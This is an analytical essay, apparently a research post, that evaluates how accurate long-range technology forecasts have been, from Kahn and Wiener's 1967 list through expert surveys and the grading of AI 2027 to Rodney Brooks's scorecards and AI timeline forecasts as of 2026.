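Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims on their list. This could mean only that they gave most of the innovations a good chance, so *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) tried to infer their confidence from another list in the book. It has 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have taken even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between one to five and five to one correspond to probabilities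 between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought each innovation on the main list more than 83% likely. At 90% each, with 45% coming true, their Brier score would be 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

Muehlhauser called this hugely overconfident, but could not say whether 45% was a good result, because nobody had polled experts on the same list in 1967. Karnofsky, in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, argued that people often get 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right but present them with far too much confidence. He thinks the overconfidence shouldn't obscure their ability. That is fair to Kahn and Wiener as thinkers, but less useful to a company that planned around their list in 1967, because it couldn't tell which predictions would come true.

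### Whether and when

The consultancy Tauri Group, later renamed BryceTech, checked 300 technology forecasts for the US defence department, assessing separately whether each predicted event happened and when. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a usable forecast had to include a technology, a predicted event and a time frame, and be clear enough to compare with later evidence. The researchers allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003.

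Fye, Mullins and two colleagues published the results in 2013. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those 11 to 20 years ahead did, which they thought was worse than random guessing. They excluded longer forecasts as outliers. Of the nine attributes they tested, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate dates, while experts had the largest share of predicted events that happened at all, on time or not.

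Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, repeated the exercise with forecasts of ten years or more, on population, energy, the economy and other subjects as well as technology. Her team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They could verify 435 and left out 12 with extreme timing errors, all of them failures. One of the 12 was a 1964 forecast that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942.

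Of the remaining 423 forecasts, 36% came true within the allowed window, another 20% came true outside it, and 44% had not come true when the team checked.

| Method | Forecasts | Came true at some time | Came true within the window | Average timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 5.0 years |
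| Scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 17% | 10.1 years |

The timing errors cover only events that happened. In this table, experts did worst at predicting both whether and when something would happen, so the earlier finding that they are best at predicting whether it will happen did not hold up over longer periods. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA report. The differences in the table may therefore reflect the few documents used as much as the forecasting methods.

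The experts succeeded 17% of the time, less than the 21% Mullins estimated for an uninformed guess. She still concluded that every method beat guessing, but her statistical test could only detect a method that was clearly worse. The other four methods in the table scored well above 21%, but that figure depends on how she modelled a guess. She assumed an event fell at random in a 59-year period and calculated the chance that it would land inside the window.

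Mullins also found no drop in accuracy as forecasts got longer, unlike the 2013 study. But her test allowed longer forecasts a larger error, from three years for a 10-year forecast to nine years for a 30-year one. Applying her formula to each horizon separately, assuming forecast lengths are spread evenly within each group, gives a different result.

| Years ahead | Forecasts | Came true within the window | A random guess |
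|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 | 124 | 34% | 17% |
| More than 20 | 252 | 37% | 31% |

The advantage over guessing falls from 22 percentage points to 6, so the flat success rate is poor evidence that people can date events 30 years ahead as well as events ten years ahead. The model of guessing behind these figures may be wrong, but it is the only one Mullins used.

### Weapons for 2020

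The most favourable large study is about military technology. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti collected forecasts for about 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. They turned the forecasts into 81 statements. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements in fields they knew, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". Where grades differed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the scientists who knew the subject best.

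The average grade was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also reported that 81% of the statements were at least half true, and that 89% pointed to a promising direction for research. The 89% does not really measure accuracy, because a weapon still in development in 2018 counts towards it. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they summarised the record as "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

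Their rule for success was generous. They counted a statement as entirely true if a tested system existed, was on sale or was in experimental use in any technologically developed country, even if no army relied on it. This was reasonable, because armies often don't buy a weapon until a war makes it necessary, and they wanted to judge forecasts of technology rather than of wars. But one statement predicted a laser-guided tank munition, though Soviet tanks had been able to fire laser-guided missiles since the 1980s.

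Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, rewriting "it is possible, if research succeeds" as a plain assertion. This can lower a cautious forecaster's score or credit a hedged guess as if it were a bold prediction. The list also includes contradictory forecasts because it pools several writers. One forecast is that an aircraft would carry an electromagnetic gun by 2020, and another is that there would be no such guns on the ground or in the air, so at least one had to be wrong regardless of the forecasters' skill.

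They think a more serious limitation is that nobody counted the technologies the forecasters missed. Correctly predicting ten weapons does little to help an army that then faces an eleventh it didn't expect. All the other studies of this kind have the same limitation.

### Famous futurists and science fiction writers

The programmer Dan Luu made the harshest assessment. Luu took forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing them by their reputation for accuracy, and graded those with enough clear predictions. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. For Kurzweil, Luu used the same Wikipedia list of his predictions that a supporter had cited for his 86% accuracy figure.

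In Luu's account, the futurists failed because they applied one or two big ideas to subjects they barely understood and seldom studied their own mistakes. Luu contrasted them with people who had better records, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his bets. This comparison is weak evidence for the explanation. Luu chose the successful group from memory, partly because they had been right, and Yegge was mostly looking only five to ten years ahead. Caplan usually bet against other people's wild claims, a strategy that tends to win bets but is poorly suited to predicting big changes.

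To avoid selecting only successes, Arb Research scored the predictions that the science fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein made in their non-fiction. The team collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and graded each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous. The table shows the predictions made 30 or more years ahead. The percentages exclude ambiguous cases. "Hard" predictions are those that went beyond the trend of the time or were unusually detailed.

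| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right | Share right, hard predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein thought medicine would conquer cancer, the common cold and tooth decay, though he wrote elsewhere that people would still be looking for a cure for the cold.

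Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, judged the writers' predictions not great but not terrible. Karnofsky found Asimov quite impressive and Heinlein unserious. He argued that forecasters of advanced AI put in far more work than these writers did, and that even if they only matched Asimov, who was right about half the time on hard questions, that would be reason enough to take their forecasts seriously.

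Arb's results are good evidence that long-range forecasting is not hopeless. But most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned those the writer's average time horizon. The results are therefore better evidence of whether things happened than of when. The grades are also uncertain. Spicer had a language model grade some of Asimov's predictions by nearly the same rules, and it agreed with Arb on only seven of the ten predictions that both had found.

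### Why the verdicts differ

Kott and Perconti also describe a small 30-year study by Parente and Anderson-Parente (see the table below). In 1981, its forecasters predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18. Random guessing would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

| Study | Sample | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result | Main weakness |
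|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 | Eight judges' average grade was "Okay" or better | 45% | Vague wording, no baseline |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 | Up to about 20 | Event fell within 30% of the forecast's length | 38% up to ten years, 14% beyond | Left out the longest forecasts |
| Mullins | 423 | 10 to 36 | Same | 36% | Could not verify 43% of usable forecasts |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 | 30 | Event happened or not, as predicted | 72% | Tiny sample |
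| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 | Technology worked somewhere | 76% | Existing technology could count |
| Luu | Three futurists with scores | Varied | Prediction true as written | 3% to 10% | One grader |
| Leech, for Arb Research | 458 | 30 or more | Graders judged it right | 44%, ignoring ambiguous cases | Most predictions had no date |

The same forecast can be judged right or wrong depending on the scoring rule. Suppose someone predicted in 1990 that armies would use robot scouts by 2020, a working robot appeared in 2005, and most armies had one by 2025. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, the forecast is right because the robot existed in time. Mullins's rule requires the event to fall between 2011 and 2029. The forecast therefore fails if the event is the first working robot, which came too early, but succeeds if it is common use. A strict reader who requires common use by 2020 would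 mark the forecast wrong.

In Arb's data, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein also predicted what technology would be able to do more accurately than how it would affect the economy or culture. Asimov was right on 73% of his predictions about capabilities and 32% of those about effects. The figures were 51% and 40% for Clarke, and 41% and 19% for Heinlein. Equally good forecasters should therefore score higher in a study that covers only whether a technology exists than in one that covers how it affects people's lives.

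Accuracy scores also depend on how partly correct predictions are counted. Luu argued that a prediction which is only "weakly true" is false as written, whereas Karnofsky counted such predictions as successes. In Armstrong's scoring of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, counting them as successes raises the result from 12% to 24%. The 12% is not far from Luu's 7%, so Armstrong and Luu disagree more about how to classify the predictions than about what happened. Similarly, Arb's 44% falls to 37% if ambiguous predictions count as misses.

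The forecasters also had different aims. The predictions in a United Nations population report and a futurist's bestseller aren't equally risky, and nobody has measured the difficulty of both on one scale. So it would be wrong to conclude that the officers and analysts in Kott and Perconti's sample were ten times better than Kurzweil.

### Are computers easier to forecast?

Several researchers found that forecasts about computing were more accurate than others. Albright found that about 80% of computing forecasts were right, compared with less than half of the rest. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy score of 0.87 for forecasts about sensing, command and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for those about guns, vehicles and armour. Fye and her colleagues found a similar advantage for computers and robots but could not explain it.

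These results may be less reliable than their agreement suggests. Kott and Perconti calculated that a gap as large as theirs would arise by chance less than once in 200 times, but their calculation treats every statement as an independent test. Many of the statements about information depend on the same cheap chips and sensors. If the average correlation within each group were only 0.1, the 38 information statements and the 43 physical ones would each count as only about eight independent tests, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Computing forecasts may also be easier to count as fulfilled, since "pervasive business use of computers" is much broader than "human hibernation for short periods".

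Albright's explanation was that computers and communications had been getting steadily better and cheaper, and that forecasters could already see this in 1967. Mullins's comparison of methods gives this some support, since forecasts based on quantitative trends did best. But extending a trend did not always work. The trend forecasts came from three documents. NASA's *Outlook for Space* got 68% right, while a United Nations report on urban population got 43% and another on agriculture got 20%.

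Other trends also looked steady at the time. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler noted that the fastest human travel had gone from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938 and 18,000 in orbit. A reader in 1970 could have been as confident about faster travel as about better computers, yet ordinary passengers today fly no faster than they did then. Albright could see in 2002 that the computing trend had lasted, but Kahn and Wiener could not have known in 1967 that it would. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs are better evidence for forecasting from trends, because each test forecast used only past data.

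A forecaster can also predict a trend correctly but be wrong about how people will respond to it. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, but people bought mobile phones instead. Kurzweil assumed that an already rapid trend would speed up, and his forecast of computing power for 2019 was wrong by a factor of at least 46. Albright's explanation supports forecasts of cheaper and more capable computers while the trend lasts. It gives much less support to forecasts of when computers will become as intelligent as people, because those also depend on a threshold.

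### Beyond twenty years

Several hundred forecasts made more than 20 years ahead have now been graded, but they amount to fewer independent tests. Most of the documents in Mullins's study were written between 1964 and 1983 and contain forecasts for around 2000. Those forecasts all covered a period that included the same oil crises, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the rise of the personal computer. A forecaster who did well on that period may have been lucky with one or two big events.

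Muehlhauser looked for a large and varied collection of long-range forecasts with clear wording, stated probabilities and a good baseline, but had not found one by 2019. He also doubted that past forecasters had much incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent studies went back to check the forecasts, and forecasters rarely competed on the same questions. Forecasters who expected to be checked might do better. He also could not tell why some methods had worked better than others, because no one had assigned forecasters to methods at random.

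The forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock avoid most of these problems, but they mainly cover short periods. Most questions in his Good Judgment Project had answers within one to six months. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts is usually cited for the claim that accuracy falls towards chance after five years, but Muehlhauser found that the fall was smaller than he had assumed and that the results then available were mostly for three to five years. Tetlock's later results extend to 25 years, but only for slow-moving subjects such as borders and nuclear weapons.

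The longest technology forecast that Mullins analysed looked 36 years ahead, while Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of a singularity in 2045 looked 40 years ahead. Arb's collection includes predictions made 50 years ahead, but few of its hard technology predictions had a definite date, so only 18 in the whole collection were clearly right or wrong.

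## How forecasts of AI progress are turning out

The first AI researchers expected progress to come much faster than it did. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Chess took 40 years. The theorem took 39 if we count as important a sixty-year-old algebra question that a program settled in 1996, though few people outside the subject had heard of it. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky said the magazine had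 misquoted him.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave much the same range of dates, and the predictions that had already failed resembled those whose dates had not yet arrived. This is discouraging, but the dates come only from people who chose to publish one, and someone who thinks AI is a century away has less reason to write about it.

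One popular explanation for such dates is that people want to live to see the event. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for everyone on the list. Kevin Kelly turned this pattern into the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that most favourable predictions about future technology are dated just before the predictor's expected death.

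Armstrong and Sotala's data did not support the law. They estimated when each predictor would die, and only about a fifth of the predicted dates fell within five years of that time. Many were much earlier or later. A looser version, in which people choose any date within their lifetime, is almost impossible to test, because a 45-year-old with good reasons for saying "in 20 years" would also expect to be alive then. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, which may be a clue to his motives but doesn't make either date wrong.

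### What AI researchers expect

Surveys collect forecasts from researchers who might not otherwise have given a date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that experts saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compared three later surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The largest, in October 2023, had 2,778 participants.

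The survey questions covered two events. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than human-level AI because it includes physical work and requires machines to cost less than people. Full automation of labour arrives when the same is true of every occupation.

| Survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every job |
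|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for tasks moved by one year in the six years to 2022 and by 13 years in the following year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. A big jump is reasonable after a real surprise, but the researchers had not been moving steadily towards earlier dates before then. Of the 18 individual tasks that could be compared between 2016 and 2022, 15 had moved later and three earlier.

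The wording of the question affects the date even more. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines should become able to do all tasks and all jobs at about the same time, yet the 2023 dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before giving a date for all jobs, participants had to consider four occupations, including surgeon, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may well lead people to give a later date. Also, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

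Half the participants gave the year by which they thought an event had a 50% chance of happening, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen within set numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first group's answers put machines that can do every task 17 years away, and the second group's put them 34 years away. People can therefore cite the same survey for a forecast of 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116.

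Survey forecasts also depend on choices made by the analysts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose three researchers give even odds of reaching an AI milestone by 2030, 2040 and 2100 respectively. The median of those years is 2040 and the mean is 2057, and either is a valid summary.

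Wording can matter even more when probabilities are tiny. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), people asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 gave a median of 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events, the median was about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

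*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also raises the worry that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work in it. Grace and colleagues could check only whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to respond than others, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Because so many things influence the dates researchers give, the change between two surveys with the same wording is more informative than the date in either.

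### A theorem due in 2054

Few of these forecasts can be checked yet, but one has already proved wrong by decades. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers took part in the December 2024 round of the survey. Their median forecast was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

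By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the researchers were wrong about the whole field and not only about one theorem. The early proof alone could have been luck, since a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a proof by September 2026 if the chance is the same every year.

People who answered later did little better.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem |
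|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 50% by about 2054, for a problem of this kind |
| Experts on the LEAP panel | 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040, counting substantial help |
| Todd | From August 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |
| Leading human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% by the end of 2026 |

The last row, from *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), is the most striking because those forecasters were looking only a few months ahead and could see what the models of 2026 were able to do. Todd says he was wrong because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. Most people who know any mathematics would have agreed with him. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected the result, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

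Mathematics may be a special case. Programs can check many answers and some whole proofs, which makes the subject unusually suitable for reinforcement learning. A 28-year error in the researchers' forecast for mathematics therefore doesn't mean that their dates for surgeons are off by as much.

### Superforecasters against experts

AI researchers know about AI but may have no skill at forecasting. Superforecasters, who may know little about AI, are chosen for their strong records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They finished on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

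By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the organisers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
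| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Counting each percentage as one forecast gives an average logarithmic score of 1.6 for the experts and 2.6 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. A 50% forecast for every outcome would have scored 0.7. Both groups did badly, but their errors amount to fewer than four separate mistakes because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved.

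The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not expect every technology to progress slowly. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were also at least 30 times too high.

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simply extending the current trend, or even assuming no change. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend either. Part of the reason is that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that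 change slowly.

The organisers had also hoped to use participants' accuracy on short-range questions to judge whose long-range views to trust, but the correlation between that accuracy and participants' estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100 was close to zero.

### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a larger project, known as LEAP, that the Forecasting Research Institute began that year. It surveys 339 experts each month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The eighth round, in April and May 2026, included forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that beats a top-10% professional at 90% or more of the desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than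 five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Without that assumption, a forecaster with exactly the median expert's answers would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050. The same forecaster would give it a 75% chance by 2065 if it happens this century, so the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057.

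AI nearly reached the level given in a shorter-range forecast while the survey was still open. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time on METR's measure would take a person an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed three hours and six minutes. The experts also gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight-hour tasks by 2030. METR found that, from 2019, the length of tasks AI completed half the time doubled every seven months. If the 80% length grows at the same rate, it would go from three hours to eight by about March 2027.

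The panel's forecasts have been moving in the same direction as the surprises. Its members rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The superforecasters, who trailed the experts in 2022, now give earlier dates than they do for both AGI and eight-hour tasks.

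### Who came closest?

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts made over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The table uses Todd's own forecast where he gave one, and notes how it compared with the panel's.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
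|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks completed 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
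| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Output and employment | No large effect by now (most forecasters) | No large effect |

The forecast in the last row was right, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Someone who expected weak AI would naturally expect it to have little effect on the economy. Instead, AI became much stronger than expected, and the economy still changed little. A forecaster who was right about the economy but wrong about AI has not shown much understanding of how the two are connected.

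Todd chose the measures after most of the results were in, and most of them are benchmark scores or revenue. Other measures moved more slowly than people expected. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs, participants in another survey forecast a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 81%. The rows in Todd's table are also closely related. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast. Todd often chose a number halfway between the slow trend and the fast one, and the fast one continued. Anyone who had guessed that it would continue would have done well on most of the list.

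He says that if you had taken what company leaders promised within six months and expected it in six to 18 months, you would have done pretty well. By that standard, a forecast can take up to three times as long as stated and still count as fairly good. A year's delay is short by the standards of Kurzweil's predictions, but if the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it more than triples in a year.

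### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes enough numerical predictions to be graded. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means AI takes twelve months to reach a level it reaches in six months in the scenario.

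In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace for 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaging the predictions within each category and then across categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given 75%, with a median of 84%, but they thought that was a worse guide. To their credit, they made the lower number the headline. In July 2026 they raised it to roughly 75% based on newer data.

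In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. At 65% of the scenario's pace, full coding automation would take 32 months, arriving at the end of 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. At 75%, the dates would be about August 2027 and late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower progress than this calculation implies, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow down.

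The results behind the 65% average varied widely. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion, but its value reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The scenario predicted that the score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Progress in the length of coding tasks was 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on the comparison curve, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The pair also judged most of the scenario's descriptions of events to be on schedule, though descriptions are easier to grade generously than numbers.

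In February 2026, Lifland and colleagues found that AI's contribution to speeding up software research was behind the scenario's schedule. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, they calculated that it was five months ahead. So much of this change comes from METR's single estimate that an error in it could put the measure behind schedule again.

The forecasters' own dates have moved both ways.

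| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is good enough that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, so the move to 2027 is larger than it looks in the table.

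Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier shift toward later dates, during 2025, is harder to measure. *AI 2027* showed what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, and when a forecast has a long tail of later possibilities, the most likely year comes before the median. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was already 2028 when the scenario came out, so comparing the scenario's 2027 with the pair's later medians exaggerates the shift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained of substantial errors in news reports about the change.

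The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets out the spring revision. New models had kept to the faster trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to four. He also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete, from those that take a person three years to those that take one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate, so roughly a third of the shift came from a new opinion about what the job requires rather than from faster progress. Hardware forecasters had the same difficulty in estimating the computing power of the brain.

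Changing direction is not a fault in itself, and a long run of revisions in one direction would have been more suspicious.

### The sceptics' scorecards

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept the most careful record on the sceptical side. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judges that they have held up pretty well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic.

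He has good reason to be pleased. He also kept a list of 20 forecasts about driverless cars that industry executives and others had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. People called him a pessimist for saying that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027. Electric cars' share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

But most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than". Every prediction in his table about cars gives a year before which something will not happen, and only one also gives a year by which it will. A "no earlier than" prediction is correct even if the event comes a century after the date or never. Someone who predicted that nothing would change would have scored at least as well. He was right that nobody would land cargo on Mars before 2026, but he admits that the date was far too optimistic.

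Brooks's predictions that something would happen by a given date are riskier, and their record is mixed. He expected two American companies to have launched people into orbit by 2022, but the second did so in 2024. He also hoped that tour flights would carry people to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. He gave up on that later that year in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), because both companies offering such flights had stopped flying.

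Other events that Brooks forecast happened by his deadlines. Virgin Galactic flew people to the edge of space in 2018, and SpaceX put people into orbit in 2020. He also wrote that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already in print. Large language models fit that forecast, since they are built on the transformer, which was described in a 2017 paper. Brooks acknowledges that he had no idea it would be language models.

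The hardest case to grade is the robot taxi. Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By his own account, Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, had one in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this" eight years early. He puts the prediction in a category he added, "hemming and hawing", because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. His reason has some merit, since Waymo's cars blocked junctions during a power cut in December 2025 while they waited for someone to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. But his prediction did not mention remote staff, and a passenger can order a car with nobody at the wheel. A strict judge would mark it as a miss, along with the late predictions for which Kurzweil added the grade "essentially correct".

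Brooks can also be hard on himself. He predicted that 50 cities would not have robot taxis before 2028, and his later update counts services with remote staff as robot taxis, which makes the prediction easier to prove wrong. He still marked it correct a year and a half early, because Waymo would have to expand from about ten cities to 50 in 2027. The forecast looks safe, but it would have been better to wait until the deadline to score it.

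In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus also grades his own forecasts, counting 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, and predicts no AGI in 2026 or 2027. A forecast that AGI won't arrive in a given year is usually right, whether or not AGI arrives eventually. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving each year, someone who predicted every January that it wouldn't arrive that year would be right nine times out of ten, but wrong in the year it arrived.

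Brooks's record is good evidence that machines in streets, homes and space arrive later than their makers promise. It is much weaker evidence about how soon AI will automate research done on a computer, because few of his predictions concern software and he did not foresee language models, on which most forecasts of an early date depend.

### AI as a forecaster

AI systems now compete in forecasting contests, and according to Alexander they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. In August they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and AFP reported that they finished first and second.

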